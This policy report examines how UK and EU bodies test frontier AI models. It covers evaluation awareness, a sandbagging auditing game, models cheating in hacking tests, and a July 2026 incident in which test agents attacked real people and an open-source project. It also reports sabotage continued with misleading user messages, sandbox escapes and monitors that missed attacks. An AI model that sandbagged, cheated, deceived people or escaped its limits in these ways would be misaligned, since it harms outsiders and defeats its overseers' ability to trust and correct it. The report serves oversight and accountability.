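The evidence conflicts on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more requests and received better safety scores. It also cites an experiment that altered a model's internal sense of being tested, and its willingness to help with harmful requests changed. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying "this is a test" had little effect on how reasoning models behaved. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between recognising a test and acting differently, although it examined the change in behaviour closely in only one model.

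On this evidence, a clean result from a model that can recognise tests has some value, but it is weaker than it looks. In April 2026, AISI gave four Anthropic models the role of research assistants inside an AI company and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage in 297 scenarios. When asked, however, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use, so AISI concluded that it couldn't rule out different behaviour outside the tests.

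AISI also gave the models records of work in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether they would continue it. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, what it told the user didn't match its reasoning. Models may rarely face this situation in practice, but the test revealed a difference between the two that the unprompted scenarios did not show.

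Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. OpenAI published a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in September and amended it six days later. The report now cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

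One remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real use. Another is to change numerical values inside the model so that it behaves as if it were talking to a real user. Hua and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model they had trained to act differently during tests. The method requires access to the model's internals. The Commission can demand this access if an evaluation justifies it, but AISI can only request it.

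### Can testers catch a model that holds back?

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could appear harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic set up to find out whether testers would notice. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest. The team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

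A second team had 160 working hours to find the sandbaggers by reading answers, trying different prompts and probing the models' internals. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin for each model.

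Training worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Both sandbagging models performed at full strength after the investigators trained them on a single correct answer to a test question. But the honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Testers who only want to know what a model can do can use the higher score without knowing why it rose. The reason would matter if the Commission accused a provider of building a model to deceive it.

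Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that sandbags on its own. Their tests also had clear right answers, and writing out the answer to an exam question is much easier than writing a correct example of a 15-hour network attack. The study used one team of investigators and only a few models, so it can't give a general detection rate.

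### Cheating can inflate a score

A model can also get credit for an ability it didn't use. AISI says a model is cheating when it takes a shortcut to the goal by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope, for instance by looking up the solution online. On 21 July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model examined for cheating had tried to cheat, unprompted, in some of AISI's hacking tests.

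Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The other three models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI used another AI model to search the transcripts, and because that model can miss cases, the true rates may be higher. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so AISI suspects that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's ability.

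These figures count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing an ability score, and they know of no successful cheating in the published results, though they could have missed some.

Testers have to decide how to score runs in which a model cheated. Suppose a model reaches the goal in 40 of 100 runs, 12 of them by cheating. Its score is 40% if the testers ignore the cheating, 28% if they count those 12 runs as failures and about 32% if they exclude them from the total. The best choice depends on how the model cheated. An attack on the testing software reveals little about the danger to a real company, which doesn't run that software. But finding a way into the simulated network that its designers had overlooked might be the skill the test was meant to measure.

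Asking a model about its behaviour doesn't settle whether it cheated. Models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their chain of thought often didn't mention it. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it couldn't check every model's reasoning for mentions of cheating. Testers may not have time for careful reading before a launch. AISI noted that cheating significantly affected a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

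### Will these checks keep working?

In May 2026 AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study based on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups. The study reports that existing methods largely work for today's models but depend on features that future models may lack. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. For example, most current models reason in text that a person can read. If developers switch to models that reason entirely in internal numbers, testers will lose one of their best sources of evidence. The experts disagreed about whether this will happen.

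Opinions also differ on honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it seems unlikely to be caught. Some think a model that resists the temptation provides meaningful evidence of good behaviour. Others doubt it, and evaluation awareness supports their doubt, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested.

Jordan Taylor, who led both this study and the sandbagging game, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he personally considered current oversight "not great, not terrible". Taylor and his co-authors recommend that developers keep some sources of evidence out of training, because a model trained until a monitor stops finding bad reasoning may have learned only to hide it. They also want developers to name the features that a safety claim relies on. A claim that relies on readable reasoning would then come up for review if the reasoning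 stopped being readable.

### From a simulation to a real attack

Even an honest result can lose its value once models solve nearly every task in a test, because the test is then saturated and no longer shows which model is better. Harder tests help only for a while, as Zero Energy showed. On a saturated test, testers can still compare how long each model took and what it cost.

Speed would matter a great deal in a network with people watching it, which Zero Energy lacked. Suppose, as an invented figure, that security staff have a 10% chance in each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. The chance that an attack succeeds is then:

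- 0.9^15.4 ≈ 0.20, or 20%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median attack took 15.4 hours;
- 0.9^42.6 ≈ 0.01, or 1%, for GPT-6 Astra, whose median attack took 42.6 hours.

Both models' perfect scores in the simulation would greatly overstate the danger to this company. But an attacker can choose many targets. With a 20% chance of breaking into each of ten such companies, the attacker would have an 89% chance of breaking into at least one.

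A failed attempt doesn't prove that a model is safe either. An attacker can spend more, use better tools or help the model when it gets stuck. In Cooling Tower, for instance, a human hacker could have helped Mythos Preview get past the office computers that stopped it. AISI also found that the model was still making progress on the ranges when its 100 million tokens ran out, so it had not reached its limit.

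In tests of tendency, a judge also has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, and the judge is often another AI model. A forum post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, points out that most of the models Anthropic used to assess Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so they may agree because they share the same blind spots. The post argues that some of the verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, though it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. AISI reduces this problem by using human reviewers, but this takes more work.

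### Who has to prove what?

Under the EU's Code, the developer has to show that the risk is acceptable before releasing a model, and any uncertainty should count against the developer. If it can't tell whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests (sandbagging), it should leave a wider margin of safety.

If the Commission wants to act against the developer, the burden shifts to the Commission to establish the breach or serious concern. The developer can go to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

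A provider's lawyers could use most of the problems in this section to challenge the Commission's findings. If the Commission showed that a model could take over a network, they could object that the network had no defenders or that no criminal would spend so much on computing. If it showed that a model had attacked a target without permission, they could reply that the model knew the target wasn't real. That reply would have some scientific support, since Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. The Commission would find it easier to defend a finding about ability than one about behaviour, because a model that passes a hacking test honestly has the skill even if it recognises the test.

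The Commission could avoid much of this dispute by challenging how the provider tested its model, because it would not then have to prove that the model was dangerous. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art methods. If a provider tested a frontier model's hacking skills in late 2026 with only 2.5 million tokens per task, the Commission could cite AISI's July results to argue that the method was out of date.

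AISI has no decision to defend in court, so it can publish a result as a lower bound, list the flaws in the test and correct them in the next one, as it is doing with Zero Energy. But a company that wants to launch can point to those caveats. If Parliament created a regulator that relied on AISI's findings, AISI would probably have to prepare them for the same kind of legal challenge as the Commission.

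### What an imperfect test is good for

A test can be wrong fairly often and still improve a decision. Suppose one new model in ten has a certain dangerous ability. A test detects it in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. After a positive result, the probability that the model has the ability rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

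After a negative result, the probability that the model has the ability being tested for falls to about 2%. Suppose that a small budget or sandbagging reduces the detection rate from 80% to 50%. The probability after a positive result is still 53%, but after a negative result it is now nearly 6%, more than twice as high as before. This invented example shows why hidden ability weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones.

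How much certainty a government needs depends on what it wants to do. At 53%, the Commission would have good reason to question the provider or run a better test, but ordering the model's withdrawal would be hard to justify. The British advice to disconnect systems that don't need the internet requires even less certainty, because it would be sensible even if Zero Energy made the models look more dangerous than they are.

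## Can dangerous abilities be tested without causing harm?

Testers can make accidents less likely, but a realistic test of a dangerous ability still carries some risk. In biology, they can keep that risk low by using a harmless task in place of a dangerous one. Hacking tests have no harmless equivalent, because a model attacking a practice network does what it would do to a real one. Only the boundary around the practice network protects everyone else.

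The choices that make a hacking test informative also make it dangerous. Testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it the tools a criminal would have, set it a goal that is hard even for the newest models, and let it work for hours without a person approving each step. If the model gets out of the test environment, it is already equipped to do damage elsewhere.

### AISI's own accident

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using 122 runs across seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol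 took the other 2 in a single run.

Unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because most of the actions were part of one connected episode, and some later agents used what an earlier agent had left online.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. Agents also sent harmful material to other people. One member of the public suspected that some code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, stopped by people's caution rather than by a technical barrier. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had never seen a clearer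 example of an agent persistently trying to deceive a real person without being told to.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. But the unauthorised activity had started three days earlier. Nothing was monitoring the test itself, so the activity went unnoticed until a general security monitor detected it.

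AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, and contacted the others affected. GitHub and AISI removed what the agents had left behind. AISI published its account on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In it, AISI named the models, counted their actions, described its own mistakes and said it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. AISI did not announce a result in its posts up to late October.

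### Would a warning have stopped the agents?

AISI had made the task harder than it intended. In some runs, faulty instructions made success within the rules look impossible. But agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions, so the error explains only part of what happened. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

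Later experiments suggest such a warning would have offered little protection. AISI repeatedly edited Mythos 5's summary of its work to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Mythos 5 would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, often after wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It is therefore unclear whether the model disregarded the harm or treated the warning as false.

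Anthropic replayed the July run from a particular point in the transcript. Mythos 5 restarted the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because the replays all began at that point, the 83% doesn't estimate how often a fresh test would end in an attack. The gap between the models does show that the test set-up was not the only cause. AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra showed that the problem is not confined to Mythos 5.

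### The developers' accidents that summer

AISI deliberately connected its test to the internet, but the connections in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were unintended. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in their isolated test environment, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Anthropic's models entered real systems because an outside evaluation company had mistakenly left the internet connected, while the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic initially found three such cases among more than 141,000 test runs and later counted four. Cutting the connection would have prevented the accidents at AISI and Anthropic, but OpenAI had already tried to isolate its agents.

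### What AISI changed before it resumed testing

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, it announced that it could resume most of its testing. With support from the NCSC, it had made three changes:

- **Internet access:** agents no longer get it by default. Staff have to justify each use, and network controls restrict what an agent can reach.
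- **Live monitoring:** AISI now watches evaluations as they run, so that it can stop an agent that goes beyond its task.
- **Test design:** staff assume that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and they check that it can solve the task in the intended way.

The developers have set conditions too. Anthropic suspended outside cyber evaluations and restarted them on 31 August. Dey reported in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that outsiders who test its models with reduced cyber safeguards must now use isolated computers with no internet access by default, check the system's security beforehand, and monitor the model throughout. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI promised to review outside testers' requests for internet access and their rules for stopping a test.

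In the EU, a provider and the Commission could reasonably disagree over test conditions such as a ban on internet access. The ban protects outsiders but can also make a model look less capable, and the Commission can order a provider to remove constraints that interfere with an evaluation.

AISI calls its changes the first phase of the work and has warned that "no organisation's defences remain sufficient indefinitely". OpenAI's experience supports the warning. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with extra safeguards and no internet access. Singh writes in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that, three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal system.

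Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. A tester who relies on a single monitor of that kind could miss a similar incident.

### What a safer test can miss

A model tested without internet access may fail at an attack it could carry out in the real world, where a criminal's model can look up a newly published flaw, download a new tool or use another computer. Testers can copy software and documents into the sandbox in advance, but they have to guess what the model will need. They could also let it fetch software through a controlled intermediary, but that gives the model another possible way out of the sandbox. The flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited was in an intermediary of this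 kind.

Live monitoring can also distort a score. If a monitor stops a run because it mistakes a permitted step for an escape, counting the run as a failure understates the model's ability. Testers should therefore report interrupted runs separately.

AISI's September simulations of unauthorised attacks could not harm anyone, but GPT-6 Astra may have recognised them as simulations. The targets in the July incident were real, which endangered outsiders, and AISI still could not establish when the agent understood that they were real.

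The open-source maintainer had also never agreed to take part, unlike the volunteers in an uplift study. Protecting people like the maintainer justifies some loss of realism. Testers can treat a low score as a minimum estimate of the model's ability and keep improving the test, but they can't undo an attack on a stranger. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with the new precautions in place, it still found clear cause for concern about the model's hacking skills.

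### Does anybody have to report a test that goes wrong?

OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the Commission, according to Virkkunen. This doesn't show that EU law required them to, since a company may report an incident as a precaution.

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face fits the Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches. No court has decided whether the reporting duty covers an accident with an unreleased model, which depends on the disputed research exemption.

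The reporting duty would have been harder to apply to AISI's accident, even if everyone affected had lived in the EU. AISI is not the models' provider, so Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to make any report. The Act's definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and the attempts caused no known harm. Mythos 5 also may not have been on the EU market. Kumari reports that Anthropic restored access only for a limited group of approved American organisations after the US government lifted its export controls at the end of June.

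Britain has no equivalent duty, and AISI disclosed its accident voluntarily. In October Narayan promised changes to the cyber security bill that would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine. But Miller reads the amendment that followed as leaving the reporting of near misses voluntary. AISI's accident was a near miss, so other testers might never have learned from it if AISI had not disclosed it.

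### Who answers to the people affected?

The tester should bear primary responsibility, because it controls the test environment and can protect outsiders however badly the model behaves. The developer also bears some responsibility, since it trained the model and agreed to switch off safeguards. Anthropic called its own incidents a "failure of operational security" and attributed them to errors in the outside company's test environment, which explain how its models reached the internet. In AISI's case, the internet connection was intentional, and the replays suggest that Mythos 5's training also contributed.

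No British law specifically covers harm from a government AI test, so a victim would have to rely on general law. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue a government department for negligence. A company might have a claim if an agent damaged its computers, but a volunteer who only lost a few hours to a fake contribution would probably get nothing. The main hacking offence, in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, so it is hard to apply when an agent does something its testers neither wanted nor expected.

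If the AI Office caused similar damage during an evaluation, the victim could claim compensation from the EU under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The victim would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, actual damage and a causal link between them. The breach could be hard to prove if the evaluators had followed accepted precautions and the model had found an unknown flaw.

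Victims can't make a claim if they don't know what happened. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion until the company told them. Singh reported that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Prompt notification may help victims more than a right to sue, because it lets them check their systems and repair any damage.

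To notify them, testers need good records. SC Media's commentary proposes that evaluators record which version of a test they ran, how they configured it and who approved it. If they discover a configuration error months later, they can work out which runs it affected. If the Commission orders a provider to switch off its logs during an evaluation, the Commission's evaluators have to keep complete records themselves, or nobody may be able to trace an attack back to the test.

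Someone also has to investigate the tester. AISI and Anthropic have both examined the July incident, but AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model behind most of the unauthorised actions. METR's review would be more independent, though METR cannot compel AISI to change anything. AISI is also helping to develop good practice for the industry. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI does not want to impose requirements on developers. Narayan has promised a proper review of serious AI incidents, but it isn't clear whether this would include accidents caused by AISI.

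The Commission could face a more serious conflict of interest, because it enforces the AI Act and can also run tests. If a model attacked outsiders during one of these tests, the Commission might have to investigate the provider over an accident that the Commission's own evaluators had helped cause.

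## Who is qualified to do the testing, and are there enough of them?

The EU has not yet settled who is qualified to test a frontier model on a developer's behalf. The AI Office's evaluation team is about a third the size of AISI's technical staff. Outside organisations can do some of the work, but few have the skills, and those that do often rely on developers for access to the models.

### Staff, money and computers

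| Body | Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | 36 people | July 2026 | The unit that evaluates models |
| Scientific panel | 60 people | Appointed June 2026 | Outside advisers, not employees |
| AISI | More than 100 people | June 2026 | Technical staff only, without policy and operations |
| AISI | £66 million a year | June 2026 | Funding for the whole institute |
| AISI | More than £1.5 billion | June 2026 | Public computing programmes to which it has priority access |

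*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the AI Office's safety team at 36 people, and another count that month put it at 38. The AI Office sent safety questions to about 10 companies in August, so an even split would leave fewer than four people per company. They would have to read the company's answers, Model Reports and incident reports, and prepare any evaluation.

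The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such legal paperwork, so more of its staff can spend their time testing. The £1.5 billion is the value of supercomputing programmes that AISI shares with other researchers, not money it can spend. These computers help most with open-weight models and AISI's own experiments, because a closed model normally runs on its developer's machines.

The AI Office set aside €9.08 million for outside contractors over three years, or about €3 million a year. This is the closest EU equivalent to AISI's budget, but it excludes the office's own staff and computers, so comparing the two directly would exaggerate the gap.

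Members of the scientific panel serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. They contributed questions to the AI Office's November requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. But at their first in-person meeting on 23 November, they were still deciding the scope of their initial work, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

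### Recruitment and pay

Nationality limits the choice of panel members. The European Commission's call for applications (2025) provides for one to three nationals of each EU member state and of each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area. If every country had a suitable candidate, the minimum of one per country would fill 30 of the 60 seats. According to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025), at least 48 seats must go to people from the EU or EFTA states.

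Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that small countries such as Malta and Cyprus would all have an expert in advanced AI. He wanted the Commission to use the exception that let it leave out a country with no qualified candidate. He also wanted people who had tested general-purpose models themselves, since earlier EU expert groups had often consisted of generalists.

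The AI Office also has to recruit its own employees under the EU's staff rules, which fix pay by grade and normally require EU citizenship. That excludes many researchers in London and San Francisco. AISI has more freedom, and in 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, including an allowance on top of the ordinary civil-service salary. Leading developers can pay several times as much, so AISI has to attract people with the work and access to models they couldn't otherwise study.

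### Which outside evaluators are good enough?

A developer that signed the Code of Practice usually has to bring in outside evaluators, but nobody licenses them. The AI Office wants to score them on qualifications and independence, and presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026. It published a report with its replies on 21 October.

According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an evaluator should have:

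- expertise in the risk it is testing for, such as biology or computer security;
- the skills to evaluate a model for systemic risk;
- freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

A security firm might have excellent hackers but lack experience of eliciting a model's full ability. Another organisation might have both skills but get most of its income from the developer whose model it is testing, or let that developer choose its methods.

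The participants generally liked the proposal, but they asked the AI Office to clarify how the scoring would work and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence. The office describes its replies as its current views, so the system isn't final. A score could matter even without legal force, because the same office judges whether a developer's testing complies with the Act and would probably question the choice of a low-scoring evaluator.

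A score can show that an evaluator has experience, but not that its methods work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, who thinks nobody yet knows how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She also thinks results become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems of several agents.

If few organisations meet the criteria, strict standards could also make it easier for developers to skip outside testing, because the Code lets them proceed without it when they can't find a qualified evaluator. Lenient standards would produce more outside tests, though some would be of little value.

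The think tank interface proposed making outside assessments the default, exempting developers only if they had searched for an evaluator for four weeks without finding one. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, partly so that developers would be confident sharing information with them. The Code's example of a public call for evaluators lasts 20 business days, close to the proposed four weeks, but the AI Office has not introduced accreditation.

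The AI Office has a Network of Evaluators. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’* that it might become a shortlist of qualified reviewers. For now, membership is little evidence of an evaluator's quality because, according to the European Commission, people joined by giving their consent at one of two workshops.

### The Commission's own experts

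When the European Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, Article 3 of the implementing regulation requires it to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider under evaluation and that provider's competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and stay independent throughout the appointment.

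These are factors to weigh, and none automatically excludes anyone. That flexibility matters because the field is so small. SecureBio, for example, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 and is also a partner in the AI Office's contract on weapons risks. If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate an OpenAI model in spring 2027, it would have to consider any contract between SecureBio and OpenAI from the previous year. A strict ban would prevent the conflict of interest but could exclude the people who know the model best.

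The Commission must also consider whether an expert has already evaluated models for it. The regulation doesn't specify whether this experience should count for or against the expert.

Experts must protect the provider's secrets, and the Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. The provider can object in writing to an expert. The Commission may dismiss an expert who loses independence or fails to protect confidential information. It may also dismiss an expert if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This strict standard of proof should stop a provider from delaying a test with weak objections.

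Article 4 allows the Commission to find experts by publishing a call and keeping a standing list of suitable applicants, by appointing members of the scientific panel directly, or through public procurement. A standing list would be useful in an urgent case because the Commission could pick from it without another selection procedure.

Panel members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one, either when they apply or during their term. Under that wording, a researcher who left OpenAI a month before applying would be eligible. The 12-month review would apply to her only if the Commission later appointed her to evaluate a model.

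Evaluators also face few restrictions on joining a developer afterwards. Outside lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's file for a provider must report it if they join that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation. Article 3 has no such rule for the experts who test the model, although they remain bound by professional secrecy.

### Why put evaluators inside the company?

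Most outside evaluators test a model through an API shortly before release. They can measure whether the model attacks a simulated network, but not whether the company would notice one of its own agents doing so. API access would not reveal the type of vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal system in October.

Embedded evaluators would look for such problems from inside AI companies. The heads of several leading companies backed the idea in September 2026, and three detailed proposals followed within weeks.

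AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for evaluators and companies:

- **Independence:** a developer must not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
- **Several evaluators:** companies should invite organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
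- **Openness:** evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings. The company could ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as privacy or security.
- **Protection:** companies must not retaliate against an unwelcome finding, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding should continue.
- **Access:** evaluators should see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments see, and talk to staff one-on-one. Customers' sensitive data can remain off limits.

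GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* focuses on how companies use AI internally. It recommends that evaluators begin with how a company monitors its own agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how reliably the models behave as intended. It calls for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. It also argues that embedding evaluators can be safer than other forms of deep access because it allows stronger security controls.

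In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the evaluator tries to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Suppose a company claims that its monitor catches at least 95% of its agents' attempts to exceed their permissions. The evaluator could stage 200 such attempts. If the monitor catches 170 of them (85%), the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is roughly 80% to 90%, and the evaluator would reject the claim because the whole interval is below the claimed rate.

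This approach gives a clear result, but the developer chooses what to claim. A company that promised only to "monitor agents appropriately" would be hard to prove wrong. Evaluators therefore also need the freedom to investigate things the company hasn't mentioned. GovAI's continuous assessment would make this easier.

The AI Office will discuss the details of assessments at its workshop in January 2027. In its call for proposals, the European Commission asks whether evaluators should see training data, incident records and models that only employees use, and whether companies should warn evaluators about new training methods. It also asks who should settle a dispute over the scope of an assessment, and whether a report should state when a redaction affects its conclusions.

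Another of its questions is how to count confidential work towards an evaluator's record. If the AI Office ignores such work, some of the most experienced evaluators could look unqualified, but it can't check the work's quality if it relies on their own descriptions.

### Does closer access make evaluators more dependent?

An evaluator who spends months in a company's offices learns things no outsider could, but has more to lose by offending the company. She may come to share the staff's assumptions, hope for a job there or want to be invited back.

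Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, does too little to protect evaluators' independence. He says that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that the standard cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence an evaluation. In his fictional example, a developer offers an evaluator who is still testing its model a job at four times his salary.

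Some of these gaps are easy to close. A standard could require evaluators to disclose recent jobs and current offers, and bar them from joining the developer for a year or two. The AI Office's call mentions both such cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators as possibilities. But rotating evaluators requires others to replace them. If six developers each hosted two organisations for each of the Code's four risks, they would need 48 teams. The AI Office selected only 20 organisations for its July workshop, and it accepted policy expertise as well as testing experience. One organisation can supply several teams, but then the evaluators would be less independent of each other.

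Future access is harder to protect. The forum's letter would forbid retaliation, but a company can find another reason not to renew an agreement. Money from a common fund would protect the evaluator's income but would not restore her access. In the EU, the Commission could reduce evaluators' dependence on companies by appointing them itself and using its legal right to employee-level access, at least for models on the market.

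Embedding is still worth trying without such backing, because the alternative is often to know nothing about a company's internal controls. If an evaluator wants to be invited back, her damaging findings are particularly credible, but her praise deserves more caution unless she publishes her methods or a second organisation confirms the result.

### How independent is AISI?

AISI is more financially secure than most private evaluators because its £66 million comes from the government. If a developer stopped cooperating, AISI's staff would keep their jobs, but they would lose access to that developer's unreleased models and to versions without safeguards, as AISI discovered with Mythos 5.1.

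AISI also has close personal ties to the industry. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in June 2026, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and other senior scientists have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI presents this experience as a strength, with some reason, because people who have helped build frontier models know where to look for weaknesses. But under a strict rule on former employees, the same experience would count against some of them if it were recent.

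AISI says it is the companies' partner and does not regulate them. In October 2026 it wrote that it wanted to contribute its expertise to industry-wide standards. When asked about access to the latest models, Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test them, The Indian Express reported. Neither statement covers what AISI would do if a company threatened to withdraw access over a damaging report.

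AISI's publications are better evidence of its independence. It has reported that leading models cheated in its tests and that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission, and both findings reflect badly on developers. There is no public evidence that it has softened a finding to please a company. However, pressure could affect what AISI chooses to publish, and its published reports would not show this.

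AISI could address some of this doubt by publishing the terms of its agreements and listing any access that developers refused. In its letter, the forum asks for similar openness from embedded evaluators. AISI could publish this information without new legislation, though it might have to leave out some details for security reasons.

### Sharing the work between governments

The EU and the UK belong to an international network of AI testing bodies, along with Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations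 driven forward*.

Members have also tested models together. In a 2025 exercise, they ran shared tests on AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber misuse, mainly to improve their methods. Such exercises can show whether two teams get the same result from the same test, and whether a safeguard that works in English also works in other languages.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance on best practice, which AISI says is meant to support outside evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls these evaluators "crucial to supporting trusted adoption" of advanced AI. According to AISI, the network's members have yet to agree on what evaluators should test first when money, people and time are short, how much they can publish without helping others reproduce a dangerous ability, and whether they should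 all use the same report template.

The UK also works with individual countries. On 25 May 2026 it signed a memorandum with Australia, under which the two institutes will share information about frontier models, carry out research and develop good testing practice. They may also exchange staff, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A newer institute could get an experienced tester more quickly this way than by hiring one.

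Governments can share testing methods more easily than models or results. AISI can give away its Inspect software, but it receives unreleased models under agreements whose terms are mostly secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is allowed to share unpublished findings with Australia or the EU.
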